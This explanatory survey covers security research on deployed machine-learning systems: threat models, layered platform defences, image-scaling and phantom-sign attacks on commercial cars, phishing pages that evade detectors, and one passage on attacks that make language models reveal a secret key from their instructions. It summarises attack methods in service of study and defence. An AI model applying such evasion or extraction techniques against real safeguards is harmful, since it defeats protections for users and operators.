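# Security research on deployed machine-learning systems: how it differs from attacks on toy models, and how to choose a target

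## What are toy models and deployed systems, and why did research begin with toy models?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Such systems filter spam, flag phishing pages, help to steer cars and answer questions in ordinary language, so some people have reason to fool them. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), puts the number of papers on the subject at more than 11,000 between 2021 and July 2024. Researchers who have counted what such papers test found that most experiments were on models the experimenters had built themselves.

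In a typical experiment, a researcher downloads a public set of labelled photographs, trains an image classifier on it (a program that gives each picture a label such as "cat" or "dog") and looks for a slight change to some pixels that makes the classifier answer wrongly. She has access to every part of the model, can try as often as she likes and sees at once whether a change worked. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which has a co-author at Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes how the task differs for a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link on Facebook. The classifier that examines the picture is only the last of several defences, and if his post disappears, he usually cannot tell which of them caught it.

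The researcher's classifier is a toy model, also called a benchmark model. Toy models stand in for systems in use, and researchers usually train them on public datasets. Facebook's defences are a deployed system, or production system, which means a product or service in use, including everything around its model: input processing, rules, other models, account checks and people. The word "toy" describes the model's role and is not a criticism of the research, which has serious arguments in its favour.

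### Attacks and threat models

Evasion means getting a harmful input past a system meant to detect it. The best-known tool for it is the adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues define it formally. Let M be a trained model, x an input and y the true label of x. Adding a change ε produces an adversarial example x′ = x + ε if

1. the true label of x′ is still y,
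2. M(x) = y, so the model was right before the change, and
3. M(x′) ≠ y, so the model is wrong after it.

Condition 1 excludes edits that change the correct answer, such as painting a dog over the cat. Condition 2 excludes pictures that the model already misjudged. The definition doesn't require ε to be small. For example, a malware author can change many bytes of a file, as long as the program still runs, because nobody looks at the bytes before a detector does.

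Many machine-learning papers use "evasion" more narrowly, to mean any error that an attacker causes in a trained model. Apruzzese and colleagues object that in security, evasion is a goal, which an attacker may reach without an adversarial example, for instance by tampering with the training data or bypassing the model.

Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. An attacker who can insert or modify some of the samples may reduce the model's accuracy or plant a backdoor, a pattern that the model learns to associate with an answer the attacker chose. The attacker can then trigger that answer by adding the pattern to an input. Model extraction, or model stealing, recovers a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers. A stolen copy can be worth money, and the thief can also use it to rehearse an evasion in private.

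Which of these attacks is possible depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Security researchers usually divide it into goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. The spammer's goal is to keep a picture up long enough to get clicks. He knows little more than that Facebook bans such pictures and uses software to find them. Like any user, he can open accounts, post, and vary what he posts. His strategy, the plan he bases on these three things, might be to crop the picture and spread it over many accounts. Readers need to know all four parts to interpret a success rate, because an attack that always works for someone with a copy of the model may be useless to someone without one.

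The largest technical difference is in what the attacker knows. An attacker with full knowledge ("white-box") has the model's parameters and can compute its gradient, which shows, for every number in the input, whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's error and by how much. He then shifts all the numbers in the direction that increases the error, and repeats. An attacker with only query access ("black-box") can send inputs and see outputs. He has to work out that direction from the outputs, or train a substitute model, attack that, and hope the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. The form of the outputs matters. If a detector returns a spam probability that drops from 0.83 to 0.79, the attacker learns that his change helped, but he learns much less if it returns only "blocked".

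Outsiders rarely have full knowledge of a system, but Vassilev and colleagues say the main reason to assume they do is to test the system against the worst case, because a defence that holds against someone who knows everything should also hold against someone who knows less. They regard query-only attacks as the most practical. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), which compares the assumptions of research with AI use in practice, found that outsiders' access to models and training data is often more restricted than papers suppose, but confirmed that all six of the attack settings it examined do apply in practice.

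Terms such as "white-box" and "gray-box" are also used inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose "white-box" attacker knows the model but not its training data, and another that calls nearly the same attacker "gray-box". A third paper says in a single sentence that its attacker has "no access to the target model" and has "API access" to it, meaning the attacker can query it through a programming interface. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend replacing the box terms with perfect, limited or zero knowledge, and saying which component of the system the attacker knows.

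### The bounded-perturbation problem

Much of the early work on images studied a narrow version of evasion with a fixed limit on the change. A computer stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Under a common form of the limit the attacker may move every one of these numbers by at most 8 levels. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a person looking at the picture will hardly notice. With the numbers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the attacker's problem is to

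maximise loss(M(x + ε), y), subject to |εᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every i,

where i runs over the numbers in the picture and the loss measures how far the model's output is from the correct label.

Such small changes can do harm because they add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a size common in public datasets, contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose the simplest possible model multiplies each number by a weight and sums the results into a score, and the weights have an average size of 0.1. An attacker who shifts every number by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score can raise it by up to 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6, even though no number moves by more than about 3% of its range. In a neural network, the relation between input and score is more complicated, and the attacker uses the gradient in place of the weights.

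This problem had great advantages for research. According to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the early problems had clear goals, fairly simple target models, simple threat models and an obvious measure, accuracy on a test set. The limit on each pixel also meets condition 1 in the definition above. A picture of a cat still shows a cat after its pixels change by 8 levels, so nobody has to inspect thousands of altered pictures to check.

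Results also become comparable. Suppose one group reports that a classifier gets 95% of ordinary test pictures right, and still gets 50% right after an attack within the limit. If a second group attacks the same classifier on the same pictures under the same limit and brings its accuracy down to 30%, the first group clearly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

Images also suited the method because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, gradient methods apply directly to their pixel values, which are continuous or nearly so. A word in an email, by contrast, cannot be changed by three per cent. A researcher who trains her own classifier also needs no permission to attack it and pays no query fees.

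The limit was a poor description of what attackers do. Rando and colleagues call robustness within such a limit necessary but not sufficient. A model that fails within the limit is certainly fragile, but one that passes may still fail when someone crops the picture or blurs a logo. They say even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after more than ten years of work.

### Two lines of work around 2013

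Attacks on learning systems are older than the pixel problem, and the first ones targeted systems used for security. Rando and colleagues trace attacks that get spam classified as safe mail to work by Graham-Cumming in 2004. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted the automatic generation of worm signatures (patterns used to recognise self-spreading malware on a network) in 2006 and spam classification in 2008.

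In his talk *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini traces modern adversarial examples to two lines of work that began around 2013. One was only about generalisation, meaning how well a network applies what it has learned to new inputs. In this line, Szegedy and colleagues found that deep neural networks err on inputs that closely resemble ordinary ones. They had no particular attacker in mind and were interested in what the errors revealed about the network. The other line, which includes the work of Biggio and colleagues from the same year, considered security and treated such errors as something an adversary would look for and use.

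Apruzzese and colleagues credit the finding of Szegedy and colleagues with making the field popular, which partly explains the field's choice of problem. Somebody who wants to know what a network has learned has no use for account checks, rate limits or human reviewers, and would leave them out of the experiment. Later papers left them out too, even when their stated subject was security. In his talk, Carlini judged that researchers had become very good at generating adversarial examples, and he urged them to turn to real systems with realistic threat models.

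### Open, closed and invisible systems

Apruzzese and colleagues sort real systems by how much of them an outsider can see. An open system has public source code. Their example is OpenPilot, a driving-assistance program that anyone can download and take apart, so a full-knowledge attack on it is realistic. A closed system is proprietary, so users can send it inputs and see its outputs but cannot inspect its code or components. Google Translate is a closed system that is free to use. Some closed systems are also restricted, meaning that they charge a fee or limit the number of queries. An example is Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet.

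An attacker can't observe even the outputs of an invisible system, or sees them only late and mixed with the effects of other systems. For example, an ordinary user may not know whether Facebook's spam defences did anything, when or why they acted, or what changed as a result. A phisher would face a similar problem with a commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues examined. To learn how the detector classified his page, he would have to subscribe to the company's product, fetch the page through it, and wait to see whether the page appeared on a blocklist.

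The engineers who run Facebook's defences can see all of them, even though the site's users cannot. A researcher outside the company therefore has very little of the information that the gradient methods from the pixel problem need, and doesn't get the quick answers that even query-only methods depend on.

### What researchers have tested

The best data on how far the literature leaned towards toy models covers only 2019 to 2021. Apruzzese and colleagues went through the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences (ACM CCS, USENIX Security, NDSS and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) published in those years. They kept the 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them, and two team members read each one independently.

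| Feature of the 88 papers | Share |
|---|---|
| Studied only deep learning (neural networks) | 89% |
| Experimented on "benchmarks" | 80% |
| Used image data | 63% |
| Experimented on real systems | 20% |
| Considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |

The 80/20 split between benchmarks and real systems is rough. In the detailed account by Apruzzese and colleagues, the 80% covers papers that attacked models or systems the researchers had developed themselves, some of them on private data. The 20% includes attacks on very popular published models, such as the object detector YOLO, as well as on commercial products. They list 16 of the 88 papers, about 18%, as attacks on real systems: nine on closed systems, six on open ones and one on both. None of the 88 attacked a real invisible system, although defences against spam and phishing are often of this kind. Apruzzese and colleagues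 suspect that researchers have trouble getting permission. They also stress that each paper is legitimate on its own, and that the blind spots come from the general direction of the research as a whole.

The count leaves out machine-learning conferences, so it doesn't show the share for the field as a whole. It also ends before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which much of the research moved to large language models, the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Even within the three years counted, the share of papers using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to about 50% in 2021.

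A direct successor to this survey is hard to find. The nearest is *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only about half concern the security of the models themselves; the rest use language models for tasks such as finding software bugs. The review found that 34 of the 72 papers (47%) at least partly extended their conclusions to models their experiments had not covered, often larger and more capable ones. It did not count how many papers tested deployed systems.

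Evertz and colleagues' own experiments suggest that estimating one model's weakness from another's is risky. They ran the same 16 attacks, each meant to make a model reveal a secret key from its instructions, on several models. The attacks succeeded in about 18% of attempts on the small open model CodeLlama 7b but in about 1% or fewer on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so an estimate of GPT-4o's weakness based on CodeLlama would have been far too high.

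*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) provides a more recent count for one narrow area. It covers 34 works on AI systems that search the web over many steps to write a report, and on search engines that answer in generated text. Of these works, 55.9% used simulated or offline document collections in their evaluations and 32.4% used the real web. The share of realistic tests is higher than in the older survey, but the two figures measure different things, since an experiment can use live web pages without attacking a commercial product. Nine of the works dealt with deep research agents proper, and none of them carried out a complete poisoning attack on a commercial one.

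## What does a deployed system contain that a toy model lacks, and do laboratory attacks still work on it?

A spammer on Facebook has to get past four layers of defence, which Apruzzese and colleagues call automation, access, activity and application. A researcher who trains a nudity detector on public images and then fools it has attacked a stand-in for one component of the application layer.

### Facebook's four layers

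The automation layer checks whether a person or a program is performing an action. It covers both reading and posting, whether or not the visitor has an account. It stops the usual query-only attack, in which a program submits thousands of slightly altered pictures. People don't use Facebook like that, so the site can block the program for its speed and repetition before a classifier processes any pictures.

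The access layer checks whether a user gained the ability to post legitimately. Posting requires an account, and most malicious activity comes from fake or hijacked accounts. Attackers also use fake advertiser accounts and stolen access tokens, which let a program act on a user's behalf.

The activity layer analyses behaviour. A spammer who wants to reach many people has to act differently from an ordinary user in how he interacts with other accounts, his mix of actions and his speed. Changing the pixels of his picture doesn't hide these differences.

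The application layer contains the content classifiers that papers usually attack, such as detectors for nudity and hate speech. It comes last because the other three layers are general and stop bulk abuse whatever its content, mostly with well-known security practices, some of which need no machine learning. Those layers can't stop a real person with a genuine account who posts something forbidden by hand. Apruzzese and colleagues expect that if the earlier layers work well, most violations that reach the classifier will be small in scale and come from real users. The classifier therefore usually faces someone who has broken a rule, perhaps without trying to hide it, and seldom someone running an optimisation program.

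A blocked spammer can't easily tell which layer caught him, because the layers share information and each may combine neural networks, simpler models and hand-written rules. If a detector scores an account as suspicious but not highly enough to block it, Facebook may limit the number of actions the account can take. A separate component then determines whether to ban the user, remove the post, demand a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be hard for programs) or wait. The same picture can get different responses on different days for reasons outside the attacker's control, so he can learn little from his queries.

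Other security products have a similar structure. Network intrusion detection systems often send traffic that matches a known attack pattern down a separate path without machine learning, so a simple rule may catch an attacker who has carefully prepared to evade the model.

This account of Facebook comes from people with inside knowledge, but Apruzzese and colleagues give no pass rates for the layers, so outsiders can't check how much each layer contributes.

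### A worked example

Invented numbers show how much the earlier layers could matter. Suppose an attacker has a method that fools the content classifier 90% of the time, which would be a strong result in a paper. Suppose also that he passes each of the three earlier layers half the time, and that the layers work independently of one another. His chance of getting a post through is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.1125, or about 11%.

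| Result of one attempt (illustrative) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Automation layer blocks it | 50% |
| Access layer blocks it | 25% |
| Activity layer blocks it | 12.5% |
| Content classifier blocks it | 1.25% |
| The post appears | 11.25% |

Attempts fail 88.75% of the time, and the classifier accounts for only 1.25 points of that, or about 1.4% of the failures. An attacker who edits his picture after every block is therefore working on the wrong problem about 99 times out of 100. Even if he perfects his method, so that it fools the classifier every time, his overall chance of success rises only from 11.25% to 12.5%. Finding a reliable way past one of the earlier layers, for example by posting by hand, would double his chance to 22.5%.

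The 11% result depends heavily on the assumption that the layers are independent. An old, genuine account that a person operates by hand may pass all three early layers for the same reason. If passing one of them always meant passing all three, the overall chance would be 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. The chance could also fall below 11% if an account that barely passes the access layer faces stricter limits in the next one.

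A defence can still fail when each attempt has a low chance of success. With 20 independent attempts at 11.25% each, the chance that at least one post appears is 1 − 0.8875²⁰, or about 91%. The layers make the attacker use more accounts and time for each success. Apruzzese and colleagues describe this as the purpose of security mechanisms in general, because an attacker with enough resources can get past any of them.

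### Attacks on the parts around the model

Additional components also give an attacker more to attack. One example is the step that shrinks a picture before it reaches the classifier. Deployed systems need this step because many image classifiers accept only a fixed size, such as 224 by 224 pixels, and users upload pictures of different sizes. Toy models often don't need it because the pictures in their dataset are already the right size.

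Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is not believing*, automated an attack on common image-scaling methods. It produces a picture that shows one thing at full size and something different after shrinking. For example, the simplest scaling method can reduce a picture from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224 by keeping one pixel from every block of 10 by 10 and ignoring the other 99. An attacker who knows which pixels it keeps can change only those. A person viewing the full picture then sees 99% of the original pixels and perhaps a little noise, while the classifier receives a picture chosen entirely by the attacker.

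Apruzzese and colleagues point out that the classifier in this attack correctly labels the picture it receives, but the scaling step has changed what the picture shows. Making the model more robust to small changes therefore doesn't help. Quiring, Klein and colleagues observed in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020) that the attack doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it threatens most systems that scale their inputs.

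The flaw is easier to fix than most weaknesses of neural networks. If the program averages all 100 pixels in a block instead of keeping one, changing one pixel by the maximum 255 levels moves the average by only 2.55. The attacker then has to alter so much of the picture that people notice. Quiring and colleagues also developed a defence that they say prevents every variant of the attack, and they tested it against attackers who adapted to it.

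Attackers can also exploit the rules that determine how a system responds to what it detects. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) investigated "phantoms", flat images of people or road signs projected or displayed near a road. Two commercial advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS), the Tesla Model X's and the Mobileye 630, treated phantoms that appeared for a split second as real objects. In one demonstration, the researchers added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard, and a Tesla on autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. An earlier version of the paper reported that phantoms could also make a car steer into the oncoming lane.

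These attacks needed no gradients and no copy of the detector. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the researchers correctly guessed that developers prioritize human silhouettes, because failing to stop for a person is the worst mistake such a car can make. On this reading, the whole system correctly follows its developers' policy, and the attacker exploits that policy. One could object that a detector that mistakes a projection for a pedestrian has made an ordinary error. Either way, a test that measures only how well the detector labels photographs would miss the problem.

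Phantom attacks can still work when digital billboards are defended against tampering. To avoid those defences, *bAdvertisement* (2022) put a phantom sign into a printed advertisement, which an attacker could do at the printing house, and a Mobileye 630 PRO read it as a legitimate traffic sign. The paper also shows a Tesla interpreting a Burger King sign as a stop sign and the moon as a yellow traffic light, with no attacker involved.

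A more general countermeasure is to check whether a detected object is real. In the earlier version of their paper, Nassi and colleagues present a model that does this by examining the object's context, its surface and the light it reflects. The model's AUC is 0.99, meaning that it ranks a randomly chosen phantom and real object correctly 99% of the time. That is a good result for a detector, but a carmaker would still have to decide how often the check may reject a real pedestrian. A car passes far more real people than projected ones, so even rare mistakes of that type could kill more people than the attack.

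### What insiders found in a deployed product

The attacks on cars came from outsiders. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) instead draws on full access to deployed systems with millions of users. The researchers did the work at Microsoft Research and call the targets systems "in our organization", without naming the product. They report their experience in general terms and give no success rates, so their observations are best read as testimony from insiders.

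Researchers have often found vulnerabilities in the ordinary code that combines the outputs of several models. For example, one model may decide whether an input is valid and pass it to a second model, which acts on it. If the first lets an invalid input through, the second receives data unlike anything in its training, and the code after it may behave unpredictably. An attacker can use this to gain control, or at least to learn something about the system from its odd behaviour. Improving the accuracy of each model separately doesn't fix these errors.

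The same team found the systems surprisingly hard to break. Even attackers who knew every software component and the model's architecture and parameters seldom succeeded on their first attempt. Evtimov and colleagues conclude that a system should stop answering after several suspicious inputs, much as a bank locks a card after repeated wrong PINs. A toy model has no such limit, and researchers seldom have reason to report how many attempts failed before one succeeded.

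The usual advice to reject invalid inputs is hard to apply to phantoms. Evtimov and colleagues argue that a car should treat a printed or projected road sign as invalid, but the large datasets used to train detectors don't label such images separately from real signs, so a detector trained on them will find both. A second model could filter out the fakes, but it might also be vulnerable to adversarial examples. Evtimov and colleagues found that the methods for checking inputs were less robust and more improvised than the models they protected.

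Repairs were also slow, so flaws in the model could persist for a long time. Suppose a system stores a numerical description of each user's face and compares it with a new photograph at every login. A new model may produce different numbers for the same face, so engineers can't simply replace the old one. Evtimov and colleagues saw dependencies like this, where a company had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had produced enough data. The team had more success leaving the model alone and placing separate defences in front of it, which engineers can change quickly.

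### Are ordinary software flaws the easier way in?

Bruce Schneier, a security writer and cryptographer, goes further than Evtimov and colleagues. In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2020), he predicts that most attacks on these systems will not target the machine learning at all. He cites an experiment in which researchers printed a plastic turtle that a classifier identified as a gun from any angle. Someone who broke into the computer could get the same result by swapping the labels "gun" and "turtle", and the software would not detect the change. Likewise, a thief can reconstruct a model through thousands of careful queries or copy the file from a badly protected server.

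Schneier bases his prediction on the history of cryptography. Academics have found mathematical weaknesses in many ciphers, but attackers outside universities mostly bypass encryption by exploiting the software, networks and people around it. Even ciphers that specialists consider broken are often harder to defeat than the computers running them.

Schneier himself points out that the analogy is imperfect, because machine learning is much less sound mathematically than cryptography, so the model may not be the strongest part of the system. He also notes that attacking the model is safer than breaking into a computer, since the attacker uses the system as its owner intended, by sending it inputs. Such an attack may also scale better than hacking machines one at a time.

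Which route is easier therefore depends on the target. An attacker can show a phantom stop sign on a billboard without breaking into the car's software, though he may have to hack the billboard. Schneier's case is stronger for model theft, because an unprotected file gives the thief an exact copy at once. The findings of Evtimov and colleagues fall between the two positions, because the flaws were in the code that joined the models, but attackers reached that code through the models' inputs. Schneier gives no count of attacks to support his prediction. He still wants research on adversarial examples to continue, partly because it teaches people how the models work.

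### From academic detectors to commercial cars

Traffic-sign recognition allows a direct comparison between laboratory and product. Researchers have published many attacks on academic sign detectors, and anyone can buy or rent a car with a commercial one. The attacks are physical, so the attacker places a sticker or printed pattern where the camera will see it instead of setting pixel values directly. The pattern has to work at many distances and angles and in different light.

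Attacks can succeed against commercial products. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system under real driving conditions, and describes this as the first successful physical attack of its type on a commercial classifier. However, one success doesn't show how often published attacks work on cars they weren't designed for.

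*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) is the broadest test. The researchers tried existing academic attacks on four commercial cars, drawn from a list of five named models, and published the results under codes such as C1 and C2. Of the 30 combinations they tested, 2 succeeded (6.67%), compared with the 51.6% success rate reported in the original papers. A standard 95% confidence interval for the lower rate is about 1% to 22%. The interval is only a rough guide because the combinations share cars and attacks, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

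The researchers name "spatial memorization" as one potential major factor. A car with this feature remembers a sign it has detected and where the sign was, and keeps displaying it even if the camera loses sight of it. Academic tests usually score a detector on individual pictures, with no memory between them.

Memory can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. As an invented example, suppose a car's camera takes 20 pictures of a stop sign as the car approaches, and a sticker hides the sign in each picture with 95% probability. The attack would have a 95% success rate in a test on individual pictures. But if the car keeps a sign in memory after detecting it once, the attack succeeds only if the sticker works in all 20 pictures. If the results are independent, the probability of that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Memory helps an attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there.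 A pattern that passes for a sign in only 5% of pictures would be detected as one at least once in 20 pictures with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Successive video frames resemble each other, so a real car's looks at a sign are not independent, and a manufacturer may require several detections before the car accepts a sign. But the example fits a finding by Evtimov and colleagues that physical adversarial examples are unstable on video. The model's output is close to what the attacker wants in some frames, but the effect disappears in others.

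Spatial memorization can't fully explain why the attacks failed, because they also failed on the car labelled C1, which lacks that feature. Both successes were on C2, which has it.

### Attacks that fit one model too closely

Another likely reason for the failures is that a pattern developed on a substitute model may exploit peculiarities that only the substitute has. This can be tested without a car. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) did so in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, for attacks that make a detector detect a stop sign where there is none. They compared an older method, SIB, which adjusts individual pixels, with their own, DiffSign. They pasted each pattern into 1,000 street scenes and other backgrounds, at varying sizes and angles, and ran eight public detectors on the results.

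| Detector | SIB | DiffSign |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 98.6% (substitute) | 92.8% |
| YOLO v4 | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| YOLO v5 | 0.5% | 82.2% (substitute) |
| YOLO v11 | 3.0% | 84.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.4% | 99.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 6.7% | 100% |
| DETR | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| SSD | 1.8% | 81.8% |

SIB works almost every time on YOLO v3, the detector it was designed for, but rarely on any other. It almost always fails even on YOLO v4, a later version of the same detector. Since an attack that works on one public model can fail on another from the same family, its success on a public model is poor evidence that it will work on a product whose model is unknown.

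DiffSign transfers much better. It uses a text-to-image generator. As the picture forms, the program repeatedly checks it with YOLO v5 and steers it towards something that YOLO v5 detects as a stop sign. A second check keeps out features that would let a person recognise a stop sign, above all the word "STOP". The result looks like street art or an advertising logo, which an attacker could print on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. Ma and colleagues found that the detectors rely heavily on a sign's shape and colour, while people rely mostly on its text. A pattern that exploits a tendency shared by many detectors is more likely to work on an unfamiliar one.

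They then tried the method on two unnamed cars from leading brands. One can't recognise stop signs, so they mainly used a pattern meant to look like a 5 km/h speed limit. On one car they also used a fake "children crossing" sign. They drove each car past the pattern ten times per scenario while a passenger in the back watched the displays. After each run they moved the car away until its memory had cleared. The fake sign appeared on the display in 97% of the runs.

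This is strong evidence that an attack developed on a public model can work on a product, but all the drives took place on a sunny afternoon, and a sign appearing on the dashboard doesn't prove that the car would brake. Ma and colleagues tested braking only in a simulator, where the car stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs and never stopped for the older attacks. It stopped because the detector recognised the new pattern from much further away, which gave the car time to react.

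The disguise was also imperfect. In a survey of 121 people, 21% mistook the pattern for a real sign, while 90% recognized a genuine one. But only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find it odd.

The 6.67% rate is the share of combinations in which older attacks worked on any of four cars, and the 97% rate is the share of drives in which a single new attack worked on two, so the two rates don't contradict each other. Ma and colleagues also designed their attack to transfer, and spatial memorization favours their goal of making the car detect a sign that wasn't there. Together, the results suggest that an attack's success rate on an academic detector is a poor guide to whether it will work on a given car, but that a team that sets out to fool commercial cars can still do it.

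### Speech and translation

Laboratory methods also ran into trouble against speech recognition. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Chen and co-workers, who found that no existing gradient-based method could be used directly against real speech-recognition systems, even with estimated gradients. Chen's team used knowledge of audio instead. Zheng's group attacked a real speech recogniser without sending it any queries. They reasoned that any such product has to turn natural speech into text, so they built features of natural spoken commands into their adversarial recordings to make them more likely to transfer. Both teams found knowledge of what the product had to do for its ordinary users more useful than the mathematics of a substitute model.

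An outsider who successfully attacks a complete product may not learn which part of it failed. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an attack on Google Translate, by Pajola and a co-author, that causes a wrong translation by changing certain characters in the text. Nobody outside Google can determine whether the error arises in the translation model or in the code that prepares the text for it. If the cause is a bug in that code, Google may be able to fix it in an afternoon, and researchers learn nothing about other translation models, whereas if the cause is in the model, other companies' products may have the same weakness.

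## Do real attackers use the methods that papers study?

Researchers carried out all the attacks in the previous section. Real attackers also get past the machine learning in deployed systems, but the evidence suggests that they rarely compute gradients. Instead, they crop or blur images and misspell words. Researchers disagree about what follows from this, because nobody sees every attack, and attackers who succeed with simple methods today may need better ones later.

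Apruzzese and colleagues found few reports of the kinds of attacks that papers study in the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned 2 results, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned 6. A keyword search misses reports that describe an attack in other words, and the database includes only failures that somebody noticed and made public. The team therefore also looked at a security company's records.

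### Phishing pages that confused a detector

A phishing page imitates a real company's website, usually to collect passwords. The security company's detector runs several image classifiers on a screenshot of each page, including one that identifies the logo and one that looks for text-entry boxes. The detector then scores how likely the page is to be phishing. If the score is clear, it blocks or allows the page automatically. Otherwise, it sends the page to human analysts.

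In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Apruzzese and colleagues limited their search to imitations of the 40 websites that phishers targeted most. Two of the researchers looked through the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had 100 candidates, after inspecting about 4,600 pages. The pages they discarded had confused the detector for other reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background that was missing from its training data.

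| Tactic | Pages (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Altered company name in the logo | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Duplicated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, which means many pages combined several tactics. Most of the common ones make it harder for software to read the company's name. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and anyone with an image editor can use them.

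Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be certain how an attacker made a picture without asking the attacker. Someone who blurred a logo may have guessed that the blur would work, or may have used a program that tried hundreds of blurs and kept the best one. The researchers consider guessing more likely, since simple changes already worked and an attacker has little reason to do more.

The study is also limited because all 100 pages came from the queue of uncertain cases. A very good adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so no analyst would see it. The study is therefore good evidence about attackers who partly fool the detector, but weaker evidence about the best attackers.

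### Why cheap methods are attractive

In a July 2022 Twitter discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reprint, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that attackers need more resources to build a tool that produces many different malicious files than to compute an adversarial example. The files must have no common feature by which a defender could recognise them all. He expected Sophos to block most of the published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. He also asked why the company should prioritise adversarial examples when many more common attacks already got past its detectors.

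Battista Biggio, whose work helped start the security line of research in 2013, replied that his group had never tried to bypass a complete antivirus product. It wanted to show that certain designs, such as neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. He also thought an automated search could find blind spots even in complex systems. Apruzzese and colleagues think both men had a point but were talking about different attackers. Berlin was worried about large-scale attacks, while many papers are about subtle attackers.

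Spam shows why scale matters. A single spam post earns almost nothing, because hardly anyone buys the fake sunglasses it advertises. The spammer has to post a great deal to make money, so he can't spend hours on each picture.

Simple methods can also beat detectors built to resist attack. In a 2020 malware competition, teams first submitted detectors, and attackers then received 50 malicious Windows programs to disguise. The disguised programs still had to do their damage, and the attackers could see each detector's score. The winning detector combined known malware patterns, machine learning and a layer meant to defend against attackers who probe it with queries. It stopped 77% of the malware submitted in the attack phase. The winning attackers still got all 50 programs past every detector by embedding each one in another program. They wrote that known, simple techniques had been enough.

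### Queries, days and people

Papers on query-only attacks often measure the attacker's effort by the number of queries. A 2021 phishing competition shows that this can be misleading. The organisers gave contestants the code of ten phishing pages and asked them to change it so that the pages evaded seven detectors but looked the same in a browser. Contestants could submit any page and received a phishing probability from each detector. A page earned one point for each detector that gave it a probability below 0.1, so a perfect score was 70. Ties went to the team that had used the fewest queries.

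Four teams got 70 points within the 42 days of the contest.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | day 31 | day 42 | two people |
| 2nd | 343 | day 31 | day 41 | size not given |
| 3rd | 608 | day 5 | day 12 | one person |
| 4th | 9,982 | day 17 | day 42 | size not given |

The winners' attack used about 47% fewer queries than the third-placed attack. But the winners were a team of two who finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. A criminal would probably prefer to have a working attack a month earlier, even if it took 288 more queries.

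Nobody knows how many hours either team worked, because the organisers recorded submission dates and a team could prepare for weeks without submitting anything. The winners said they first considered copying the detectors, which takes many queries, but changed their plan when they saw that the leader had used only 343. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account because, only seven hours after the leader's last submission, the winners submitted nine pages that evaded every detector, so they had probably started well before.

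The public leaderboard also affected the result, because from day 12 everybody knew that 608 queries were enough for a perfect score and that the winner would need fewer. The winners saved queries by changing the page code in sophisticated ways, which took a lot of expertise. The fourth-placed team seems to have automated most of its attack, so that attack may have taken the least human effort even though it used the most queries.

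If each query had cost one cent, the fourth-placed team would have paid about $100 and the winners $3.20. The difference of about $97 would barely pay for a few hours of a specialist's work. The number of queries can still matter for other reasons. For example, Facebook's automation layer may block an attacker who sends too many. A paper that estimates the real cost of an attack should therefore report the working time and skill it took as well as the number of queries.

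### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover incidents that companies never made public. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues anonymously surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning, from at least 26 countries. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said they had seen someone circumvent an AI system or workflow. The researchers then asked what had happened.

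| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Attack on machine learning | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem | 4 |
| Blank or too vague to classify | 9 |

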